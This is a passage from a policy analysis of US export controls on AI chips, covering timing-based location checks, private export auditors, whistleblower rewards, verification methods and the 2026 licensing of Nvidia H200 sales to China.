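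A chip that doesn't reply is a more common problem. Many data centers have firewalls that block these messages, so owners would have to let them through. Chips also go offline for repairs, change owners and, as Jensen Huang testified, sit in boxes for weeks or months. If a company had exported a million chips and 5% of them were offline for ordinary reasons, BIS would have to account for 50,000 chips that didn't reply, and it couldn't tell a smuggled chip from the others by its lack of a reply.

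The check also can't locate a chip in transit, because a chip without power can't respond. For this, American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters report described in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). Those trackers follow a box for a short time, while a location check could continue for as long as the chip is in use.

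Continued checks could help with a trick that CNAS describes. In one reported case, a smuggler had 2,400 AI chips delivered to a data center in Malaysia, installed them to fool inspectors, and then sent them on to China. With regular checks, the chips would have passed while they were running in Malaysia, then failed or stopped responding after the move. BIS would have known roughly when the 2,400 chips disappeared, and a large group disappearing at once is a much better lead than one chip in a warehouse. With the registry that Grunewald and Fist want, BIS would also have known the last declared owner.

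Chips that smugglers have already delivered are harder to deal with. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* suggests that a software update could in principle make it possible to locate Nvidia chips already abroad. But a Chinese owner of smuggled chips has no reason to install the update unless the chips stop working without it. Location checks also would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in permitted countries or using chips made in China.

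The Foundation for American Innovation also says timing methods have a median accuracy of about 60 miles, which it calls enough for near-perfect country-level accuracy. That is fair for a chip in Brazil but too optimistic for one near a border, such as in Gdansk, because half of all estimates are off by more than the median.

### Privacy, backdoors and remote shutdown

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the exchange of signals would show nothing about what the chip was doing, or even exactly where it was. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, and says it would not allow invasive monitoring without the owners' participation. That description fits a check that only shows a chip is not in China well, but the assurance is weaker for some of the other uses that Brass Gershovich and Aarne list, such as detecting large clusters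 and estimating the size of the model they are training. Brass Gershovich and Aarne acknowledge that a system would need oversight to protect civil liberties, but leave open who would run it.

Critics compare the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US National Security Agency in the 1990s, which had a deliberate backdoor that let officials read private communications. Its designers had said it was secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the backdoor in 1994, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a location check gives nobody access to the owner's data. But any new software that handles keys and accepts messages from outside can contain mistakes.

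Foreign buyers may worry more about remote shutdown. In 2025, after members of Congress proposed location checks, the Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia answered that its products had no kill switches or backdoors and that both were a bad idea. Checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither. But the worry has some basis, because Brass Gershovich and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if nobody could verify its location. They compare it to printers that reject cartridges from another region.

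The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks for exported AI chips, offers less legal protection against kill switches than supporters sometimes claim. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids them, but the passage it quotes only says that the bill should not be read as requiring one. A manufacturer could apparently still add a kill switch, or another law could require it, which would matter to foreign customers who distrust the US government.

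### CSET's assessment

The most thorough independent study is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen conclude that location verification would help BIS by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. They describe the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and think the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS had described many of these shortcomings in 2024, but its summary emphasized the low cost more.

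In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise explained to Tavenner how the team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Only timing checks and physical inspections met the team's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then compared the cost of these two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

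That result strongly supports the timing method, but it depends on the ranges the researchers chose for their inputs. The scenarios can't replace a trial on exported chips, which would show how many diverted chips fail the check, how many stop responding and how many honest owners look suspicious. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on the leads, since a failed check doesn't show what happened to a chip.

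CSET's recommendations fill in much of what IAPS had left open. CSET recommends that BIS begin with flexible rules that let companies try different methods, then decide after a test period whether to require a particular one. It wants a single body to keep track of where every chip should be, even after the chip is sold, because responsibility could otherwise get lost. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

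### The dispute over feasibility

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby TechNet and other groups asked Congress to reconsider the "burdensome" chip-tracking requirements and review their technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

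The technique is only partly new. Network researchers have located computers by timing their replies since at least 2004, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the main approaches as relatively mature. But nobody has tested a large system for AI chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a related objection, that the proposal doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. That criticism has some force for chips in warehouses and behind firewalls, but less for a large cluster in regular use.

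Nvidia already has some of the technology. In 2025 it acknowledged that it could develop a system to send limited information about a chip's location and configuration. That December it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. It would not discuss whether the software could help prevent smuggling. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) recounts that when MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power. Nvidia's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute.

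Fleet Intelligence is a tool for customers. A customer who is hiding chips would not use it or share the results, so it is not a smuggling check by itself. But it suggests that Nvidia could report a chip's country without great technical difficulty.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had gone further in private. He said that when he discussed technical safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the technology, but he also wants the bill to pass. He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

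His account is plausible because it fits other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its products. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, didn't expect the update to take much work. The demonstration on the H100 showed that the basic exchange works on a chip that smugglers sell, but not that the system would work for a million chips or against a government trying to extract the keys.

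So the association and Foster may be arguing about different things. Nvidia can very probably make its chips answer a timed message, but whether a mandate is feasible also depends on the deadline and how much tamper resistance the law requires. The Chip Security Act would allow 180 days, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years, so a rule that required stronger protection for the key might be impossible to meet by that deadline.

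Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid license before it could connect. This would deal with the problem of silent chips, because a smuggled chip could no longer ignore the landmark servers and keep working. It would also create the kind of remote control over chips that Nvidia's foreign customers have been worrying about.

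## Inspections, private auditors and paid informants

A failed location check shows only that something may be wrong, so someone still has to visit the data center or question the buyer. IAPS thinks BIS has too few people for this work and that its computer systems are too old. IAPS researchers have proposed two ways to catch more violations without making the agency much larger. Private firms would inspect exported chips at the buyer's expense, and insiders who reported violations would earn rewards.

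### The shortage of inspectors

According to IAPS, BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all the products it controls. IAPS believes that BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. In June 2025, Grunewald (2025) reported in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region that includes Singapore and Malaysia. IAPS was still using that figure in March 2026.

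In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year after they arrive. Managers did not always make sure that staff carried out these checks or reviewed the results on time, according to Salehi (2026), in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*. The late reviews are arguably more worrying than the low percentage. Many controlled goods may not be worth a visit, but an inspection is of little use if nobody acts on the results, and hiring more inspectors would not fix that. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments also severely limits what BIS can check inside China, according to a House committee chairman's report that the law firm Baker McKenzie summarized in *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*.

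BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025. Congress raised it by 23% for fiscal 2026, to about $235 million, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the whistleblower bill. The Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Fiscal 2027 began in October, but the committee was still preparing a draft on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

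Either amount would more than double the 2025 budget, so lawmakers seem to be moving toward what Grunewald and Hammond asked for. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think even $450 million would not fully close the gap. BIS would first have to recruit and train inspectors, and it also has to keep weapons technology from other adversaries.

### How export auditors would work

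*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a 2026 working paper by Grunewald and Onni Aarne, proposes that private firms do much of the inspecting. A firm would first apply to BIS for accreditation, then write a plan for monitoring the goods, which BIS would have to approve. Applicants might include the big accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and start-ups.

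BIS could require a buyer to hire an auditor as a condition of an export license. Or it could create a license exception that lets buyers with an approved auditor get certain goods without a license. Honest buyers would probably prefer the exception because they could get their chips sooner. But BIS would give up its own review of the sale, so a careless auditor could do more harm.

After delivery, the auditor would visit sites at random. In a data center, an inspector would check that the number of servers matched expectations and examine a few closely. Chipmaking machines are so large that smugglers rarely move them across borders, so an auditor would mainly check who was using them and for what. Auditors would report any evidence of a violation to BIS, which could penalize an auditor that did not carry out its approved plan. Grunewald would also let auditors develop cheaper alternatives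 to visits.

Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people at BIS could start the proposed program in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. BIS has some experience from its Validated End-User program, under which it vets foreign companies in advance, reads their periodic reports and coordinates visits to their sites.

### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That makes 420 inspections in six months. As an illustration, suppose that every inspection has the same small chance p of exposing the diversion, and that the inspections are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all 420 fail is (1 − p)^420. For a 95% chance of detection,

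1 − (1 − p)^420 = 0.95

which gives p ≈ 0.0071, or about 0.7%. This could describe a million chips spread evenly over 140 data centers, if the auditor picked one at random each time and always noticed when chips were missing.

On the same assumptions, half as many visits would still give a 78% chance of detection. It matters more whether each visit has an independent chance of catching the smuggler, because a company that fools one inspector can probably fool the next. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers that didn't work, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection. If a fifth of smugglers could fool every inspector, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to 76%, and extra visits could not raise it above 80%.

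Random inspections are much better at catching large diversions than small ones. Suppose an inspector checks 100 chips at random in a data center that should have 7,000. If 1,000 are missing, the inspector will almost certainly notice. If ten are missing, the chance is only about 13%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) has a similar calculation for a hypothetical world with 2.5 billion AI chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 chips, but only 58,000 for one involving 100,000. Missing small diversions is a limited drawback, since two cases account for most of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases.

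But smugglers told reporters that delivery took weeks, so six months would usually be enough time to get the chips into China before an auditor noticed they were missing. BIS could still punish the buyer and stop the next order.

Grunewald estimates that the audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their purchase price, which implies an average price of $50,000 per chip. Even at half that price, the audits would cost a buyer only 0.01%, too little to affect a sale. But with 840 visits a year, the estimate allows only about $3,000 per visit. That seems low for a trip to a foreign data center, including the inspector's pay and the time needed to test whether servers work, unless the firm has staff nearby. Grunewald calls the figure an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods. The cost might exceed it if inspectors had to guard against replicas,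 but even a tenfold increase would be minor for buyers.

BIS could hardly do this by itself. If it used all of its roughly 1,500 checks a year on AI chips, it could cover about 1.8 million chips at this rate and would have no checks left for anything else.

### When the buyer pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the importer has a reason not to find problems, because the importer wants a clean report and can choose another firm next year. Companies that are hiding something have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor, and price competition among auditors could make one easier to find.

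Other audit markets give some support to this worry. In *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found that when the law requires audits, the extra demand comes from smaller companies with little reason to want one, and smaller audit firms with less experienced staff do the work. They suggest that low-quality audits may limit what such mandates can achieve. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) compared four ways of finding auditors for a global clothing brand's suppliers, and the brand's own employees recorded more violations. BIS officers resemble those employees because they work for the party that wants to know about violations. Neither study is about smuggling, and it is probably harder to be vague about the number of servers in a room than about working conditions or a company's accounts. But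 an auditor still has to decide how thoroughly to check, for instance whether to switch a server on.

Grunewald's safeguards are accreditation, BIS's approval of each audit plan, and penalties for auditors who don't follow their plans. These should deter firms from skipping inspections. They are less useful against a firm that makes every visit but asks few questions, because it has technically followed the plan. A large accounting firm would also risk its reputation, but a small company set up to do these audits would have less to lose.

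It would be safer if BIS assigned the auditor and the importer only paid the bill. BIS could also repeat a few inspections without warning, so that auditors would know their work might be checked. Repeating one in 20 would take 42 visits a year per million chips, which BIS could manage even with its present staff.

Auditors would also miss chips that never enter the system, because someone who buys servers in the United States and ships them abroad under a false label has no reason to hire an auditor.

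### Paying insiders to report

An inspector may find that chips are missing without learning who knew about it. BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew of the violation, and criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. The House chairman's report called the criminal standard nearly insurmountable, though Baker McKenzie notes that prosecutors regularly win such cases. An employee who has seen company emails can provide evidence of who knew.

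IAPS wants BIS to copy a program that Congress created in 2010 for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays people 10 to 30% of the penalty when their information leads to a successful case. For example, the brokerage Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 for misusing customers' money, and the SEC later gave three informants $83 million, or 20% of that amount.

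By June 2025 the SEC had paid informants more than $2.2 billion. Grunewald divides that sum by 30% and 10% to infer that the informants had helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The later IAPS brief gives a figure of over $6 billion for the past decade, so the true total is probably near the bottom of Grunewald's range. Some of those cases might have succeeded without the informants. Grunewald acknowledges that there is little research on whether the program reduces wrongdoing, but the existing studies suggest it has reduced financial reporting fraud, deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programs.

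The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program at BIS. Informants whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30% of those penalties. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a deal, so an informant who reported a $100 million shipment could earn between $20 million and $60 million if BIS imposed and collected the full fine. A new Export Compliance Accountability Fund would receive penalties that now go to the Treasury and use them to pay informants, review reports and tell people about the program.

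Informants could report anonymously, and the bill would protect them from retaliation by their employers. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. If it was, BIS would have to open an investigation and keep the informant updated. Grunewald thinks speed is important because few people will risk their careers for a reward that may take ten years to arrive.

Foreigners could also receive awards, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. Singapore's case over $390 million of servers began with an anonymous tip, so at least some insiders will talk without a reward. IAPS also mentions that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. The violation became known only when an independent research firm took a Huawei chip apart. TSMC could face a fine of more than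 $1 billion, so whoever exposed the violation might have earned $300 million.

The Treasury already has a program that rewards people who report money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged informants to use it. But the program pays only when the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so someone whose report led to a civil penalty from BIS alone would get nothing.

### Where rewards would fall short

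Small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia often handle smuggled chips, and many have no money or business in the United States. BIS would need a foreign government's help to collect a fine, and the company might be unable to pay it. An informant would then receive little or nothing. The program would therefore be more useful against American server makers and distributors, or against foreign companies such as TSMC that depend on American business. IAPS recognizes this limit but thinks there are enough violators within reach.

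IAPS expects the fund to build up enough money within a year or two, based on BIS's penalty record since fiscal 2011. Annual penalties in that period ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million. However, these figures include criminal penalties, and under the version of the bill that IAPS examined, only BIS's civil penalties would go into the fund. A run of ordinary years could make the start slower than IAPS expects. The recent rise in penalties reported in CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) should help, but the government has also cut back on training and outreach, so fewer potential informants may hear about the reward.

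IAPS called the bill well designed but suggested several changes:

- BIS should spend the fund only on awards and the program's core work. If penalties could pay for enforcement in general, BIS would have a reason to impose unjust ones to raise money.
- Criminal penalties should also go into the fund.
- The bill should set a clear order of priority for spending.
- The exceptions for information that someone obtained through a crime may be too broad.

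IAPS lists the change on criminal penalties among its minor points, but it may be more important, since federal prosecutors have handled the largest smuggling cases. The Senate has since passed the bill with an amendment, according to Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, so the current text may differ.

Companies worry that employees will exaggerate or go to the government before telling their managers. The SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. It also rewards those who raise a problem inside the company first, and in fiscal 2021 three quarters of informants had done so. Someone might stage a violation to claim the reward, but the violator would lose more in penalties than the informant could gain. An employee could still profit by tricking an employer into breaking the law, though Grunewald knows of no case of this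 in other successful programs.

Informants would also add to the work of an agency that already reviews some of its own inspections late. IAPS answers that insiders bring better leads, with documents and context, and that BIS could pay investigators from the fund. That seems right for a detailed report about a large exporter. But many reports will be worse, and if BIS has too few people to sort them within 60 days, they may dismiss a good one.

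### What a check can show

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think the government or companies could introduce within about a year. They define verification as getting information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has broken the controls. The methods cover where the chips are, who has acquired or has access to them, and what they are doing. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry out most of the checks. The ratings in the table are for effectiveness.

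| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location** | | | |
| Tracing export documents | Whether a company's direct sales went where it declared | Forged papers and later resales | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | High cost and staged equipment | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Whether chips stay in place | Faked footage | Medium |
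| Video tour directed by an auditor | Whether selected chips are on site | Faked footage | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether selected chips are close enough to arrive on time | Swapped labels and incomplete ownership records | High |
| Timed signals | How far away a working chip can be | Chips in transit or storage | High |
| **User** | | | |
| Stricter customer checks | Whether a buyer has links to a restricted company | Hidden owners and changes after the sale | Medium |
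| Audits of customer checks | Whether the exporter checked its buyers properly | Customers the exporter doesn't report | Medium |
| **Use** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Whether the buyer's stated purpose is plausible | Front companies with a believable business | Low |
| Audits of cloud computing | How much computing a customer used | Customers who divide work among providers | Medium |

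A high rating is supposed to mean that state-linked organizations, buyers using shell companies and professional smugglers would all find a method difficult to evade. That rating is generous for on-site inspections, given the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case, and for timed signals, which depend on keys that a government laboratory might extract. The ratings are based on Avellar and Grunewald's judgment, not on tests. To make inspections harder to fool, they suggest that inspectors compare the people they meet with a list the company sent in advance, test that the equipment works and look for tampered labels. The best confirmation is to have a chip identify itself with its cryptographic key while it is switched on.

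The least familiar idea is the return request, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would examine the chips and return them. Data centers already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study of Nvidia's A100 and H100), so removing a few more should not disrupt them much. If a company had diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it had diverted 1%, the chance would be 26%. A company might also have time to bring a diverted chip back before the deadline, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, which should make it harder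 to bring a chip back from China unnoticed.

Video inspections cost less than visits, but AI can now produce convincing fake footage in real time. To guard against this, an auditor can ask for something unpredictable, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras can also film one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another. Avellar and Grunewald took some of these ideas from nuclear inspections. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, partly because they concentrated on particular facilities. Auditors who only count chips at declared data centers could make the same mistake. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine methods, such as continuous timed signals, occasional video inspections, and visits when something looks wrong. They also hope that experience inspecting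 chips will help governments monitor future AI agreements, although a country that signed one would have to accept inspectors on its own territory.

Exporters would check users by collecting the names of a buyer's owners and directors and comparing them with official lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links. These checks should catch a careless front company before it receives any chips, but they can't catch a new company with clean records or show who gets the chips later. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that people who intend to evade the controls won't admit it on a form, so a signed promise about the final user adds little.

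How the chips are used is the hardest to verify. An exporter can ask why a small biology laboratory wants thousands of chips, but a smuggler can buy or set up a company with a more plausible reason to order them. Cloud providers have more information because they keep records of what each customer rents. They could estimate the number of calculations a customer performs by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the time. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 calculations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10^24 calculations. An auditor could compare the result with a legal limit, if BIS set one, but a customer might rent from several providers to stay below it. Providers would have to share information to detect this, as banks do to detect fraud.

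BIS also can't tell from the total what the calculations were for. The total could help it notice a company training a very large model, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an unusually large amount of computing.

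## Legal routes to American chips: licensed sales and rented computing

In January 2026, the Trump administration began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In November it restricted another legal route to American chips, renting them in data centers abroad. IAPS wants strict limits on both routes because a licensed or rented chip can train an AI model just as well as a smuggled one.

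### The January 2026 rule

BIS released its policy of case-by-case review on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the policy covers only certain chips going from the United States to buyers in China and Macau.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, and its memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Weaker chips also meet these limits, but the tariff that accompanies the policy names only the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, IAPS therefore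 expected BIS to approve only those two, and warned that no law would stop the administration from extending the policy to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

Exporters must certify that, since a chip's launch, they have sold less than half as many units of it to China as to users in the United States. They must also certify that the exports won't delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer needs a plan for screening its own customers and keeping the chips physically secure. It must list the remote users it expects in China and other countries of concern, and promise to keep out prohibited users such as the military and intelligence services. If it rents out the chips, it must also promise not to transfer model weights without BIS's permission.

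Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product's performance and security, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported. The testing also makes the 25% fee possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips are made abroad, so sending them to an American laboratory counts as an import and the government can charge a tariff. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive in court, though it notes that Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from the sales.

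### How many chips the cap allows

The legal cap depends on how many of these chips American customers have bought. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts US sales of the H200 and MI325X at a little under two million, which gives a cap of about 890,000. The institute's January memo rounds this to 900,000 and credits an analysis by Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS. IAPS expected the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter, then level off as American customers moved to newer models.

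The memo's claim that BIS is essentially giving China "millions" of chips doesn't follow from these figures. Growing by 150,000 a quarter, the cap would take nearly two years to reach two million, and IAPS expected the growth to stop eventually.

IAPS compares the cap of 900,000 chips with Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese factories can make 60,000 to 160,000 Blackwell equivalents a year, or about 227,000 to 606,000 chips of the H200's Hopper generation. IAPS concludes that the cap equals about two years of Chinese production. That is right for the middle of the range, but the full range gives a year and a half to four years. IST reported a similar comparison, in which just under a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that China was likely to make in 2026.

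### What the chips would add

IAPS concludes in its second analysis that sales at the full cap of 890,000 H200s would increase China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. That implies a projected level of about 356,000 H200s (890,000 ÷ 2.5), which is within the Institute for Progress's range for a single year of Chinese production. IAPS therefore seems to be comparing the sales with what China would make in a year. China also has chips from earlier years, including smuggled ones.

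Other figures imply a much larger starting level. In its later brief on remote access, IAPS calculates that 670,000 H100 equivalents would raise China's total by about 60%, which implies that China has around 1.1 million. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling (about 660,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly a third of China's compute) imply a total of about two million. The figures are comparable because an H200 calculates as fast as an H100, although it has more memory.

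| Starting level | H100 equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| One year of Chinese production, low estimate | 227,000 | about 390% |
| Level implied by IAPS's figure of 250% | 356,000 | 250% |
| One year of Chinese production, high estimate | 606,000 | about 150% |
| Total implied by IAPS's brief on remote access | 1.1 million | about 80% |
| Total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimates | 2 million | about 45% |

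Even a 45% addition would be large for one change in licensing policy. But officials who read that China's computing power would more than triple might reasonably worry more than the evidence justifies.

According to IAPS, 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data center had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month. Serving users may be the more realistic use, because the H200's large, fast memory is especially helpful for running finished models.

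### Why IAPS calls the conditions unenforceable

IAPS thinks that most of the conditions are sensible but that BIS has no good way to check them. To find out whether sales to China were delaying American orders, BIS would have to rely on the exporter's word or wait for a customer to complain. To check the condition on manufacturing capacity, it would need to see the order books of companies such as TSMC, which have no reason to volunteer them.

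The problem is worse once the chips are in China. A buyer could move them or let someone else use them without the exporter finding out, and the exporter can't make a Chinese cloud company screen its customers. IAPS quotes a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel", which are unlikely to reveal that someone is sending model weights across a Chinese network. An H200 also has no kill switch. BIS could refuse further sales, but IAPS argues that a buyer who has received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction may not need any more.

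That last argument is weaker than the others. BIS can approve small quantities and make the next license depend on how the buyer behaved, and a company that wants to stay competitive will want newer chips within a few years. But this gives BIS leverage only if it detects violations, and its inspectors need Beijing's permission to visit.

Another difficulty is that checks on who uses the chips, however well BIS enforces them, can't keep the Chinese military from using models trained on those chips. IAPS cites scholars who found dozens of tenders in which the People's Liberation Army sought tools built on DeepSeek's models, and procurement records showing that it wants AI for command and control, surveillance, battlefield decisions and deepfakes. The army doesn't need its own H200s for any of this. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an officer can download a model that a civilian company trained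 on licensed chips, and BIS's list of approved users would still be accurate.

### The case for selling

Supporters say the sales earn money, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and reduce demand for Chinese substitutes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January that export controls should change as technology does while still protecting national security. The Commerce Department later defended its licensing by pointing to the additional security requirements.

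Jensen Huang made the argument about dependence most forcefully when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS warn that controls on chipmaking equipment send Chinese buyers to other suppliers, and that warning applies to chips as well.

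IAPS estimates that the fee could raise at most $6.75 billion, equal to 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025. That implies total sales of $27 billion, or about $30,000 per chip, which would matter far more to Nvidia than the fee would to the government. Almost any program looks small next to all federal taxes, but IAPS is right that the money alone is a poor reason to sell something the government considers dangerous.

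At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses said that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could strengthen China's AI industry and military. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said that China would probably win the AI race if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

### What BIS approved and what Nvidia sold

Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records on November 19, 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The number approved is very close to the cap that IAPS calculated, but it gives little indication of how many chips were sold.

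The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, so licenses that BIS issued later are missing. They cover AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables bear the date May 11 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped". It lists these buyers, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies:

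| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |

These add up to 572,000, which leaves about 307,000 for other buyers. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. Because the cap applies to each model separately, AMD could ship them all only if it had sold at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American users.

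BIS cut some requests sharply. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026) reports that the approvals came from 21 license applications, and that BIS approved 75,000 of the 948,950 chips requested for Alibaba and its affiliates. BIS approved everything requested for Tencent, Baidu and BYD. No buyer on the list was approved for anywhere near the 280,000 chips in IAPS's example of DeepSeek.

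Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this made him doubt whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). McGuire described the chips as "shipped", but most of those chips were never shipped. The approvals still support IAPS's view that the government can't separate China's commercial AI companies from its armed forces, since BIS evidently did not try very hard to do so.

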